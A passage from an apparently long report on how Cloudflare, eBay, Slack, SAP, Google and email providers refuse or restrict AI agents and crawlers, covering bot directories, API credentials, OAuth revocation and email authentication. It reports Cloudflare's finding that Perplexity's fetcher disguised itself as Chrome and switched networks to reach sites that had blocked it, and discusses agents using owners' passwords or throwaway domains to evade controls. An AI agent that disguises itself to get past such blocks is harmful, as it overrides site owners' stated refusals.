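The second setting blocks the crawlers from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that only collect training data. Google's crawler can still get the page, and the owner relies on Google not to train on it. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honour such opt-outs. Microsoft received the designation before its crawler could read the new rule, but the company plans to support the rule from early 2027.

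Cloudflare thus replaced its planned block on the most powerful visitors with a stated request. It was still technically able to block Googlebot in September, as it had been in July, but it changed the arrangement it offered to site owners who couldn't do without Google. Agents could gain a similar position if they come to bring in a large share of a shop's customers.

### Named agents and single users

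Until November 2026, the simple setting treated all agents alike. Cloudflare then let owners set a separate rule for each of the most widely used "personal agents", its term for products that take instructions from a person and control a cloud computer or browser. The timber supplier could now admit Meta's Muse, keep OpenAI's dots away from pages with ads and block other agents through its general policy. The bookkeeping start-up is too small to get its own setting, so its agent would fall under the general policy, if Cloudflare recognised it as an agent.

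A second control deals with one user's abuse of a shared agent. A site that uses Cloudflare's account-protection service can see when a recognised AI assistant logs in or signs up, and for which account. The service gives each account a "Hashed User ID", a code that identifies the account without showing the user's name. If someone uses Muse to break into a customer's account at the timber supplier, the supplier can write a rule against that code, and Muse will keep working for everyone else. Because the rule applies to the account, it may also lock out the customer whose password was stolen.

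This works because the site can already tell users apart by their accounts. The *Changelog* notes that the feature covers only logins and sign-ups. When an agent reads public pages for thousands of people, the site has no account to act on.

Cloudflare's tone changed along with these controls. In 2025 it had presented AI crawlers as a threat to the web's economy. By 2026 its engineers were warning website owners against refusing agents too freely, because each agent has a paying person behind it. Galilee, Papper and Galloni wrote in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, "Block it and you block your customer." Cloudflare sells tools to both agent developers and websites, so it has a commercial interest in the two doing business. But the advice is sound for the timber supplier, which gains nothing by turning away an agent that has come to pay a bill.

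### How one setting reaches a fifth of the web

Cloudflare can apply a rule so widely because its servers receive requests before the websites do. When a visitor requests a page, the nearest Cloudflare server tries to identify the visitor, looks up its category in the company's directory, and checks how the site's owner has chosen to treat that category. It then refuses the request or fetches the page. A refused request never reaches the site's own server, whether or not the visitor respects robots.txt.

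The site owner chooses a category, but Cloudflare decides which bots belong in it. When Cloudflare adds a new training crawler to its directory, every site that blocks training automatically refuses it. Cloudflare's *Say it once* introduced a feature in August 2026 that writes an owner's choices into robots.txt and updates the list of crawler names as the directory changes. Before that, a site's robots.txt might forbid a crawler that its filter let through. Cloudflare found that some crawlers treated such contradictions as a reason to ignore the file or try to get around the filter.

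Cloudflare has also centrally changed the wording of its customers' robots.txt files. In September 2025, Cloudflare (2025) counted more than 3.8 million domains that used its managed robots.txt service. It then added a set of signals to those files that by default permitted search but not training, as Windows Central's *Cloudflare updates "robots.txt"* reported. In July 2026 it added another signal, stating that crawlers may index and quote a page but not reproduce it in full. The owners had asked Cloudflare to manage their files but had not asked for these lines.

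Owners have used only a small part of Cloudflare's reach for refusal. If 17% of the sites in its fifth of the web block AI training, they amount to about 3.4% of web domains:

0.20 × 0.17 = 0.034

The estimate is rough because the two figures may not count sites in the same way. A domain may also be a national newspaper or an abandoned blog, so neither figure is a good measure of how many of the pages people want are closed to crawlers. The estimate does show the difference between what Cloudflare could do and what its customers have asked it to do.

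### The outage of 18 November 2025

The same system can also spread a mistake to many sites at once. On 18 November 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's bot detection took down a large part of its network, including sites such as X and ChatGPT. In an account published that day, Prince called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

Cloudflare's detector relies on a "feature file", a list of the traits it uses to calculate whether a request is likely to come from a bot. Bot operators change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. At 11:05 UTC that morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database. As a side effect, the query that built the file began to return duplicate entries, and the file grew past the 200-trait limit in Cloudflare's traffic software. The software crashed when it tried to load the file, and visitors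 saw error pages instead of websites.

The failure was intermittent at first because only some of the database's machines had the new permissions, so every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one. This pattern led the engineers to suspect an attack. They eventually stopped producing new files, went back to an old one and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal by 17:06.

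Some customers still used an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, at the automated end of the scale. Sites with rules to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of people, even though no owner had changed a rule and the rules worked as written.

The outage is unusually good evidence of how fast Cloudflare's changes spread, because it was an accident rather than a demonstration. A change to the way the company recognises bots reached sites around the world within minutes, and finding and undoing the mistake took about three hours. A deliberate change would be easier to undo, since the engineers would know what they had done, but any fault in it would spread just as fast.

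Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' files, and would add more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network. According to the *Changelog*, Cloudflare now runs new versions of the model behind the bot score without affecting traffic at first, compares them with the current version, and then introduces them gradually. This makes a repeat less likely but slows updates somewhat.

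### Verified bots and the dispute with Perplexity

Cloudflare's list of verified bots gives operators a reason to identify themselves. To join, an operator has to represent its bot honestly and not abuse the access it gets. Until July 2026, Cloudflare's standard bot protection let every verified bot through. Verification now only makes a bot eligible, and whether it gets in depends on the site's setting for that category of bot. The protection still blocks unverified bots by default.

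Cloudflare has been tightening the conditions for verified status. A bot that reproduces whole pages can't be verified, and one that violates a site's stated limits on reuse can lose its status. In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced regular checks on whether verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they are sending too many requests. An operator that fails these checks risks losing access to many sites at once, which Cloudflare considers a strong deterrent.

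Cloudflare had already used this power against Perplexity, a company whose AI search product reads web pages to answer questions. Customers had complained that Perplexity was getting pages from sites that had refused it. Cloudflare published the results of a test in August 2025. It had set up new domains that no search engine had listed, with robots.txt files that barred all bots, and then asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers contained details from the forbidden pages.

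Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived that were labelled as coming from Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between networks. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million of them a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. It removed Perplexity from its verified list and updated its rule for blocking AI crawlers, which free customers could also use, to recognise the disguised requests.

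Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which would be about 1% of the number Cloudflare had reported. It also argued that it was not crawling, because it fetched a page only when it needed the page to answer a user's question and did not keep the page to train models.

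Perplexity's reply addresses Cloudflare's numbers more convincingly than its test. An intermediary such as Browserbase serves many operators, so a network that sees only the browser can easily blame the wrong one. But a wrong count would not explain how Perplexity could describe pages on unlisted domains that barred every bot. Perplexity also argued that robots.txt should not bind a visit made for a user, and OpenAI has since moved towards that position. In the August test, Cloudflare had praised ChatGPT's fetcher for stopping when robots.txt disallowed access. According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed the promise to obey the file from its description of that fetcher in December 2025. If Cloudflare applies its new checks evenly, it may have to decide whether OpenAI, a much larger company than Perplexity, can keep its verified status without that promise.

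OpenAI's fetcher identifies itself, so a site can still block it when it ignores robots.txt. The site loses that option when a visitor pretends to be an ordinary copy of Chrome.

### Who controls the gate?

Perplexity also warned of a two-tier internet, in which people's access would depend on whether an infrastructure company approved of the tools they used. This concern applies whoever was right about the disguised requests, because Cloudflare decides which bots count as agents, which are verified and what evidence is enough to remove one. A bot operator that disagrees can't switch to a competitor, because the websites chose Cloudflare.

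Cloudflare also has financial interests on several sides. It protects websites from bots, rents browsers and computing power to people who run bots, and handles payments between AI companies and publishers. These interests have probably influenced some of its decisions about which bots to block, even without any bad intent.

Some large sites have a milder complaint, that the categories are too coarse. In *One size doesn’t fit all*, Alvey (2026) writes that one customer of WordPress VIP, a hosting service for big publishers, might want to admit every bot except Perplexity's while negotiating a deal with Perplexity. Another might have a deal with Perplexity but want to block OpenAI. He argues that businesses need to decide which service gets which content and on what terms. The November controls partly allow this for the best-known personal agents.

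Cloudflare's answer, according to Galilee and colleagues, is that anyone can implement the open standards it builds on, including Web Bot Auth, and that site owners can choose their own identity providers, payment processors and agent partners. They write that Cloudflare uses the same tools as its customers and has no private route. They also describe Private Access Control Tokens, a system Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already recognizes a user can issue a token that vouches for that person anonymously, and the user's agent can show it to other sites. If many sites issued such tokens, agents would depend less on any single company's list.

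In November 2026 Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take its ideas about agent identity to standards bodies. The plan appears in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), whose central principle is that users and sites should keep their responsibilities to each other when an agent comes between them. Rijo notes that Cloudflare did not name the coalition's members, so it is hard to tell how much of the web the coalition represents.

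Open standards answer part of the objection, because a rival network can check the same signatures and an agent developer can produce them without Cloudflare's software. But the standards do not determine who gets onto Cloudflare's own list, or give a rejected operator anyone else to appeal to. Site owners also have a choice, since any customer can override a default or leave. Yet Cloudflare introduced defaults because many owners never touch their settings, and it went through three versions of its rule for Googlebot between 1 July and 15 September 2026. An owner who had blocked training and then paid no attention would have had trouble saying what that block did.

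Cloudflare admits in *Your site, your rules* that its system of trust may not extend beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable". A large operator can sign its requests, publish its keys and hire someone to deal with Cloudflare, but sites may treat an agent run by a hobbyist, or by a person with good reasons to hide their identity, like any other unknown bot.

### Visitors that do not identify themselves

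The changes since July 2025 leave little doubt that one company can quickly alter the terms of access to millions of sites, and that owners can reverse the change on their own sites with a few clicks. They are much weaker evidence that sites can keep out an agent whose operator wants to get in. Most of the new controls depend on the agent being listed in Cloudflare's directory. Requests from AI assistants that Cloudflare does not recognise "appear as ordinary traffic", according to the *Changelog*, so a rule against agents does not affect them. Local agents are even harder to block, and Cloudflare's November paper deals with them separately.

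Cloudflare can add ways of recognising a disguised visitor, as it did with Perplexity, but it first had to receive complaints, set up test sites and study the traffic. Perplexity is also a known company with a public product that Cloudflare could test, which would not be possible with an anonymous operator.

The settings may encourage some operators to hide. Cloudflare argues that in search, the advantage Google gets from its mixed crawler gives newcomers a reason to be evasive. Similarly, if a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, an operator whose customers want to buy there could stop identifying its agent and use an ordinary browser. Verified status discourages this only where sites admit verified agents, so an owner who refuses all of them loses some ability to tell agents apart.

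## How do marketplaces and business software platforms refuse agents?

Cloudflare's controls mostly protect pages that anyone can open. Marketplaces such as eBay and business platforms such as Slack and SAP know more about their visitors, because people need an account to do much there. Many of them also offer an API for programs, so an agent can use either the API or the website made for people.

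A platform can refuse agents more easily at its API than on its web pages. Anyone can normally load a web page, so a site that wants to refuse agents has to tell them apart from people and will sometimes get it wrong. An API normally requires every request to include a credential that the platform has issued, so the platform knows whose program is calling before it answers. There is also little risk of mistaking a person for a program, since hardly anyone uses an API by hand.

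A platform cannot tell from the credential whether a language model is choosing the requests. An accounting program that fetches new invoices every night and an agent that decides for itself to fetch them may send the same key and the same request. The platform can easily refuse both, but to refuse only the agent, it needs the operator to disclose the agent honestly or some sign of it in the traffic.

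### Cancelling a key, a token or an app

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that identifies the customer or developer behind a program. To revoke a key, the platform or the key's owner marks it as cancelled in the platform's records. When the program sends its next request, the server looks up the key and returns an error instead of data. A platform with many servers may need a few minutes to update them all. The owner can usually create a new key straight away, so a platform that wants to keep the owner out must also suspend their account.

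Access tokens, like the one that lets the workshop's agent read the owner's mail, are more specific. Most large platforms issue them under a standard called OAuth:

1. The operator registers its agent with the platform as an app and receives an identifier for it.
2. The app sends the user to a page on the platform that lists the permissions it wants, such as reading messages.
3. The user agrees, and the platform issues a token for this app, this user and these permissions.
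4. The app shows the token with each request until the token expires or someone revokes it.

How soon a revocation takes effect depends on the design of the token. Some platforms look up every token in a database, so a cancelled one fails at the next request. Others issue signed tokens that contain the permissions and an expiry time. A server can accept these without a lookup, which is faster, but it may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, often about an hour after issue. Many apps also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens. If the platform doesn't cancel the refresh token too, the app can get another access token.

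The most sweeping step is to disable the app's registration. Every token customers granted to the app then stops working, and the platform issues no new ones. The bookkeeping start-up would lose access to all its customers' accounts on that platform, usually within the hour.

| What the platform cancels | When access ends | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| One API key | At the next request, or within minutes | The account's other keys |
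| One user's token | At the next request, or when the token expires | The app for its other users, and the user's own login |
| The whole app | The same, but for all its users | Other apps, and every user's own login |

None of these steps reverses what the agent has already done. Messages it has copied stay on the operator's computers, and an order it has placed stands until somebody cancels it. If the workshop owner has also given the agent a password, it can still log in through the web page.

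### eBay's ban on shopping agents

eBay's best-known refusal of agents concerns the web page, and it consists of words. In December 2025 eBay added rules for AI agents to its robots.txt file. According to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*, the file prohibited "buy for me" agents and named companies including Perplexity and Anthropic. eBay then put a similar rule into its user agreement, with effect from 20 February 2026 for existing users.

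Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, compares eBay's old and new clauses. The old clause prohibited robots, scrapers and "other automated means" for any purpose without eBay's express permission, so it already covered shopping agents. The new clause adds three examples: buy-for-me agents, "LLM-driven bots" (bots run by a large language model) and any process that tries to place orders without human review. eBay's email to users described the change as a clarification of its rule against scraping.

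The ban is broader than some press reports suggested. E-Commerce Times' *eBay Passes on Agentic Shopping*, for example, described a prohibition on agents "autonomously placing orders". But the February wording covers bots driven by a language model even when they only browse. If the workshop owner sends an agent to compare second-hand band saws on eBay, the agent needs permission, even if the owner plans to place the order personally.

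It is less clear which companies have eBay's permission to use shopping agents. Shopifreaks' *eBay bans unapproved agentic shopping bots from its platform* (2026) names OpenAI as an approved company. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* says only that the ban "presumably excludes ChatGPT", because eBay had helped test OpenAI's earlier web agent, Operator. That partnership makes permission likely but doesn't establish its terms.

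If eBay catches an unapproved agent, it can penalize the account holder by limiting, suspending or closing the account at its sole discretion, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas also recorded a new version of the agreement from 28 June 2026, so the February wording may no longer be current. eBay has to notice the agent before it can act, and the clause gives it no new way to do so.

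### Slack's approved apps

Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, has more control because it focused on its API. Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025), published on 29 May, announced stricter terms and a much lower rate limit for some apps. *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) applied the terms immediately to new apps and from 30 June to existing ones, giving their developers about a month to adapt.

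The changes sorted apps by how they reach customers. Apps in the Slack Marketplace, which Slack reviews, kept their existing rate limits. Apps that a company builds for its own use had no new limits either. Commercial apps distributed in any other way now violated the terms, and Slack cut how fast they could read conversations to one request a minute, with at most 15 messages per request. That comes to 900 messages an hour, or 21,600 a day. An app trying to copy a company's archive of a million messages would need about 46 days:

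1,000,000 ÷ (15 × 60 × 24) ≈ 46

An agent that needs only the latest few messages in one channel could still get them within a minute. Slack said the limit was aimed at bulk copying.

Companies that sell search across a customer's software had depended on such copies. One of them, Glean, told its customers that the new terms would stop them from adding Slack data to their Glean index, "hampering your ability to use your data" (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Salesforce replied that AI raised critical questions about how customer data is handled and that it wanted to be "thoughtful and transparent".

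In place of bulk copying, Slack offers a search service that apps can call when a user asks a question. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, an app may search anything the user is allowed to see but may not store or copy the results. Users can withdraw their consent to searches of private conversations. Slack designed the service to give language models context for their answers, but it forbids apps to train models on the data. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) listed the use of Slack data in large language models among the things now prohibited, which could be misread as a ban on both uses.

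Agents can also connect to Slack through its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is an open standard, created by Anthropic, for linking AI systems to tools and data. Each agent program must belong to a registered app and carry that app's fixed identifier. Slack says this lets customers' administrators approve the app and lets Slack control its access. It also makes the app easy to cut off later. Only Marketplace apps and internal apps may use the server. For customers who don't want to build an app, Slack lists four outside products that already work with the server: Claude.ai, Claude Code, Perplexity and the coding tool Cursor.

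Each service makes its own judgement about which companies to accept. Slack accepts Perplexity as a partner, even though Cloudflare had removed the company from its verified bots and eBay had named it in robots.txt. Slack may face less risk, because an app that reads Slack with a user's token can't easily pretend to be somebody else.

In October 2025, Slack clarified that an app must keep its policies reasonably in line with Slack's acceptable use rules but isn't responsible for violations by individual users (Slack, 2025). Otherwise, an operator with thousands of customers would risk its registration every time one of them broke the rules.

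### SAP's rules for outside agents

SAP is a German company whose software handles accounts, purchasing and stock for many large businesses. Its API policy, published on 27 April 2026, contains one of the most explicit bans on agents by any business platform. SAP (2026) prohibits customers from connecting its APIs to generative or partly autonomous AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes it endorses. SAP may slow, suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks this rule. The policy also forbids workarounds such as proxies, custom code and impersonation.

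Suppose the timber supplier runs SAP. Every night a conventional program checks the stock, creates orders for whatever is low and records them in the accounts. SAP allows this if the program uses published APIs as documented. If an agent makes the same three calls after deciding for itself that they are needed, the supplier has broken SAP's policy. The calls may be identical, so SAP has to rely on the supplier's cooperation or on differences in volume and pattern to tell the agent from the program.

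ASUG, an association of SAP customers, reports in *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), its account of a June webinar, that bots increasingly reach protected APIs with valid credentials. Agents that lack context often work by trial and error, which multiplies their calls. Christof Momm, a software architect at SAP, told the audience that the load had grown so sharply in some products that SAP had throttled certain customers to protect others on the same systems.

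In practice, SAP has restricted customers less than its policy allows. In slides for the webinar, SAP (2026) promised to talk to customers before restricting them and wrote that there were "no automatic blocks or penalty models". By July it had prohibited only one interface, ODP-RFC, which some customers used to move large amounts of data out of SAP. A security patch released on 9 June blocks that use, although affected customers can suspend the patch until 31 December 2026. SAP can enforce a ban this way when it can name the interface, but a ban on agents is harder to enforce because agents can use the same published APIs as other software.

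SAP endorses two main routes for agents. In the first, an outside agent uses the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to pass its request to one of SAP's own Joule agents, which works out what to do inside SAP. In the second, a customer uses an MCP gateway to offer chosen APIs to agents as tools. Each agent registers at the gateway and receives its own credentials with limited permissions. The timber supplier could then cut off one troublesome agent without interrupting its nightly stock program.

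Accounts differ on how much freedom these routes allow. In May, Techzine (2026) reported that SAP's Thomas Saueressig had defended A2A through Joule as the only way in for agents. Forrester also told customers in *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) that outside agents could reach SAP data only through Joule. SAP responded in its slides that customers may use any AI platform that connects through an endorsed design, including MCP, and ASUG reported in July that customers may also run MCP servers from other suppliers at their own risk. The Joule-only description is therefore out of date, though it was a fair reading of what SAP's managers were saying in May.

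By the end of October, SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, was promising "full interoperability" with outside agents through SAP's agent gateway (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*). That may well be true for agents that use the gateway, but SAP still runs it and sets the terms of access.

### Open platforms and metered ones

Other business platforms have opened up to agents, which makes it harder to argue that agents force a company to restrict its APIs. Techzine contrasts SAP with Salesforce and ServiceNow. In April 2026 Salesforce announced that outside agents could access its data and actions directly, with more than 60 new MCP tools. ServiceNow, whose software manages IT support and other office processes, followed in May by opening its workflows and approval chains to any agent. An agent can start a process the customer has already defined, so it doesn't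 have to improvise the steps. Salesforce's openness seems inconsistent with the rules at Slack, which it owns, although those rules mainly restrict who may distribute an app and what the app may copy.

Platforms that are open to agents can still limit their requests. In an article it paid *VentureBeat* to publish, SAP pointed out that personnel platforms cap simultaneous requests and that IT service platforms limit requests per user. SAP named no companies, but Workday sells personnel software and ServiceNow sells IT service software. These caps also apply to conventional programs, so they are a weaker form of refusal than a rule specifically against agents.

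Platforms can also discourage agents without banning them by metering, or charging by use. Forrester lists metering among the functions of SAP's MCP gateway, and Techzine calls the extra cost per call an "agent tax". SAP made its tool for building agents and its A2A connections free until the end of 2026. As of May it had not published prices for 2027, so Forrester advised customers to negotiate price ceilings and avoid long contracts for outside agents that depend on SAP data, including those from Microsoft, ServiceNow and Workday. A modest price might do little more than cover the cost of the traffic, but a high enough one would keep out most agents, much as Cloudflare's pay per crawl kept out crawlers that had no way to pay.

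### Protecting customers or protecting products?

Platforms usually defend these restrictions by citing load, security and privacy. Load is a real problem at least at SAP, where agents make many more calls than the older programs for which the company built its APIs. But Techzine argues that a rate limit applied to all callers would solve this, and Slack's limit of 15 messages a minute shows how strict such a limit can be.

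The security argument is stronger. SAP's sponsored article describes an attack on software packages used by SAP's customers, which happened the same week SAP published the policy. The article also warns that many MCP servers keep credentials that never expire. An agent connected through a badly made server could expose a company's accounts and orders. A platform can therefore reasonably insist on a vetted connection, but that doesn't explain why its own connection should be preferred.

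Slack's privacy argument is also plausible. If an outside index copies a private channel and an employee later loses access to that channel, the copy may not reflect the change. A search inside Slack applies current permissions. Slack's exemption for internal apps supports its claim that it worries about outsiders holding customers' data, although the exemption also lets customers build for themselves what they can no longer easily buy from a competitor such as Glean.

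SAP gives a further reason that is hard to separate from its commercial interests. It argues in its article that an agent that reads orders, deliveries and invoices also learns how SAP has organised the relations between them, which SAP regards as the product of five decades of work. Protecting this may be legitimate, but it protects SAP rather than the customer who owns the orders. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* similarly distinguishes between customers, who may still own their data, and SAP, which controls the pathways that make it usable.

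Critics also point to a 2017 case, recalled by Techzine, in which a British judge ruled against the drinks company Diageo in a dispute over more than £54 million, because staff using Salesforce had indirectly drawn on SAP data. Färbinger (2026) reports in *SAP API Disruption* that DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, has called the new restrictions unacceptable. In a DSAG survey that Techzine cites, only 3% of SAP customers used Joule in production, while 77% of those active in AI used Microsoft's Copilot. Critics take this as evidence that SAP is closing the API because its own agents aren't winning customers. Saueressig objected that fewer than 100 organisations took part, and a survey of that size can't settle the company's motives. SAP's later concessions suggest that it wants to keep customers as well as steer them towards Joule.

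### Google and OpenClaw

A dispute at Google in February 2026 belongs in a different category. Antigravity, Google's platform for writing software with AI agents, lets subscribers use Gemini models at a reduced price. Some subscribers logged in to Antigravity from OpenClaw, the open-source agent program, and used the discounted access to run their own agents. Google suspended many of them, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* (2026).

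Google was acting here as the model's host, not as a service the agents were using to carry out tasks. No shop, bank or messaging platform had refused them. Because Google also develops Gemini, this was developer-side revocation, and OpenClaw users could continue with another company's model.

Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind blamed the suspensions on a "massive increase in malicious usage" that had degraded the service for others. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, called them "pretty draconian", Business Today (2026) reported. In a complaint on Google's developer forum, *[Urgent] Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity* (2026), a user described blocks without warning and guessed that Google had recognised the software by its user-agent label or some trait of the program. The user asked Google to publish a list of permitted open-source agents.

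VentureBeat saw a competitive motive, because OpenAI had announced a week earlier that Steinberger was joining it. On 27 February Google announced that it was welcoming back everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. It kept the ban and named OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenCode as prohibited, but told people who wanted to use such tools with Gemini to get an ordinary API key, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. This makes VentureBeat's explanation less convincing, because Google was still willing to supply its models to OpenClaw users, only not through the subsidised login.

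When the same company provides an agent's model and its owner's email, cutting off access to the model may also interrupt the email. Digital Watch notes that some suspended users in this case reported temporary trouble with Gmail and Google's office software.

### Agents with no company behind them

Marketplaces and business platforms increasingly keep allowlists. eBay requires agents to get its permission, Slack reviews commercial apps, and SAP endorses particular connections. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and WhatsApp's ban on general-purpose chatbots are also about who may decide which agents a customer can use. Large AI companies have the means to qualify for these allowlists, as they do for Cloudflare's list of verified bots. But OpenClaw belongs to an independent foundation, and thousands of people run it on their own machines for their own purposes, so no single operator can promise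 eBay how every copy will behave.

Such an agent can still get access to business platforms if one of their customers takes responsibility for it. A company can build an internal Slack app around open-source agent software, and an SAP customer can register the same software at its own gateway. The platform doesn't need to know who wrote the software or trained the model, because it is dealing with an identifiable customer and can revoke that customer's credentials if the agent causes trouble.

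Someone who wants to offer a small agent to other people has a harder time. Slack's Marketplace guidelines rule out apps with fewer than ten active workspaces and fewer than 20 monthly users, as well as apps that enable financial transactions. Slack also rejects apps that only provide an MCP server and do nothing useful inside Slack. A new developer must therefore find early users while the app is still unlisted, and Slack bars unlisted apps from its agent server and limits them to 15 messages a minute. The bookkeeping start-up might find them by offering a free trial version, but a hobbyist probably wouldn't bother.

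On a marketplace such as eBay, a private person has no administrator to approve the agent and little chance of negotiating permission alone. The agent can still log in to the website with its owner's password, which breaks the rules but may go unnoticed. This is less secure than using a token with limited permissions. A platform that closes its API to small operators may push some of them to its website, where their agents are harder to monitor.

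## How do email providers and banks refuse agents?

Email has the oldest working system for turning away unwanted automated senders, and both the sender's and the recipient's email providers can use it on every message. Suppose the workshop's agent emails the timber supplier to query an invoice. The workshop's provider can refuse to send the message or close the mailbox. The supplier's provider can reject the message on arrival or file it as spam.

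When a provider closes an agent's mailbox, the agent can no longer send mail from it to anyone. But the agent's operator can open a mailbox with another provider or run its own mail server. A provider can also reject the agent's mail on arrival, which protects only that provider's users but works against any sender.

The workshop's provider can see how the agent logs in and everything it sends, while the supplier's provider sees only the mail addressed to its own users and their complaints about it. Both mostly judge senders by their conduct, so neither has to work out whether a language model wrote the message.

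### Looking up a sender on a blocklist

A blocklist is a shared list of addresses that have sent spam or other harmful mail. Specialist organisations such as Spamhaus maintain these lists, and mail servers around the world consult them. The lookup uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which normally turns a website's name into an IP address:

1. The sender's mail server connects to the recipient's mail server from an IP address, say 192.0.2.25.
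2. The recipient's server reverses the four numbers to get 25.2.0.192, adds the blocklist's domain name to the end, and looks up the result in DNS as if it were the name of a website.
3. If the address is on the list, the blocklist returns a dummy address such as 127.0.0.2, whose last number can indicate the reason. If not, the reply is that no such name exists.
4. The recipient's server refuses the connection, accepts the message but treats it with more suspicion, or ignores the result, depending on its owner's policy.

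The lookup takes a fraction of a second and usually happens before the sender transmits the message. The blocklist's operator doesn't block anything itself, but a new entry soon affects every mail server that consults the list. These servers belong to many companies, whereas Cloudflare can only apply a rule to sites on its own network.

Blocklists can also block legitimate senders, because many senders may share one IP address. MailChannels, which delivers email for web hosts, writes in *Cloudflare and Stripe Have an Abuse Problem* that one compromised customer can put a shared address on a blocklist. If the bookkeeping start-up sent mail for all its customers from one server, spam from one customer could get every customer's invoices blocked.

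### Proving which domain sent a message

A blocklist can't show whether a message that claims to come from the timber supplier really does. Email providers use three further checks for this, all based on records that the owner of a domain publishes in DNS:

1. **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain. The recipient's server checks whether the connecting address is on it.
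2. **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a signature. The sender's server signs the message with a private key, and the recipient's server checks the signature with the public key in DNS.
3. **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) links these results to the sender's address that the reader sees. A criminal could pass SPF and DKIM with a domain of their own while showing the supplier's address, so the recipient's server checks that the visible domain matches one that passed. The owner's DMARC record also states what to do with failures: deliver them, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

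DKIM works much like Web Bot Auth, but a recipient's email provider can require a signature without blocking people, because senders' providers sign on behalf of their users, including those who write by hand. A website that required signatures would block people, because their browsers don't sign requests.

### The bulk-sender rules

These checks were largely optional until February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began requiring them of bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts all mail from the same main domain together, and a sender that reaches the threshold once is permanently a bulk sender. Yahoo has no fixed threshold. Mailgun, an email delivery company, quotes Yahoo's Marcel Becker as advising any organisation that regularly sends mass mail to consider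 itself a bulk sender.

If the bookkeeping start-up sent 6,000 payment reminders to Gmail users in one day, it would need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record from then on. Google also wants fewer than 0.1% of recipients to mark a sender's mail as spam and treats 0.3% as the limit, which would be 18 complaints about the 6,000 reminders. A bulk sender that exceeds the limit can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

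Google introduced its penalties gradually. A message that fails a check may first get a temporary error, which slows the sender down and identifies the missed requirement. Google can permanently reject later messages that fail. It stepped up enforcement in November 2025. The rules cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, so they wouldn't apply if the timber supplier used Google's email service for businesses.

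Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with similar rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer accounts. Its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes sending failing messages to the junk folder at first and possibly rejecting them later if the sender doesn't fix the problem. *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains the error senders receive when Microsoft rejects their mail for breaking these rules.

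The rules seem to have changed senders' behaviour quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites figures Google gave to *Forbes*: unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, with 265 billion fewer sent in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail, which sells authentication services, itself saw 2.5 million domains adopt authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024.

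These figures measure compliance rather than spam, since spammers can authenticate their mail too. According to Google's announcement, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, or about 5.5 trillion a year. That is roughly 20 times the reported drop in unauthenticated mail.

Even so, without a new law, a few companies got millions of others to change how they send mail. They could do this because senders need to reach people who use Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook. Cloudflare had less leverage over Googlebot because its customers needed Google's search traffic. The email providers also told senders exactly what to fix and gave them time to fix it.

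### New domains with clean records

The bulk-sender rules do little to stop an agent that sends 20 messages a day from an ordinary Gmail account, because Google signs the agent's mail and the agent never reaches the threshold. They may not stop a determined spammer with many agents either. MailChannels points to a system that Cloudflare and Stripe announced in 2026, which lets an agent register a domain, pay for it and put software online after a person has accepted the terms once. The agent can also set up SPF and DKIM, so mail from these domains, which MailChannels calls "born clean", passes the technical checks on the first day.

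Stripe's default spending limit is $100 a month for each provider, which is still enough to buy many cheap domains. MailChannels estimates that even fast abuse reporting takes hours, so an operator can use a domain for one campaign and abandon it before anyone adds it to a blocklist.

MailChannels sells protection against this kind of abuse and admits that it isn't neutral. Email providers can also limit mail from a new domain until it earns a good reputation. But stricter limits make honest new businesses wait longer before their mail gets through.

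### Agents with Gmail and Outlook accounts

Google's and Microsoft's terms mainly forbid deception and abuse, whether by a person or a program. Neither company bans agents from its mailboxes outright.

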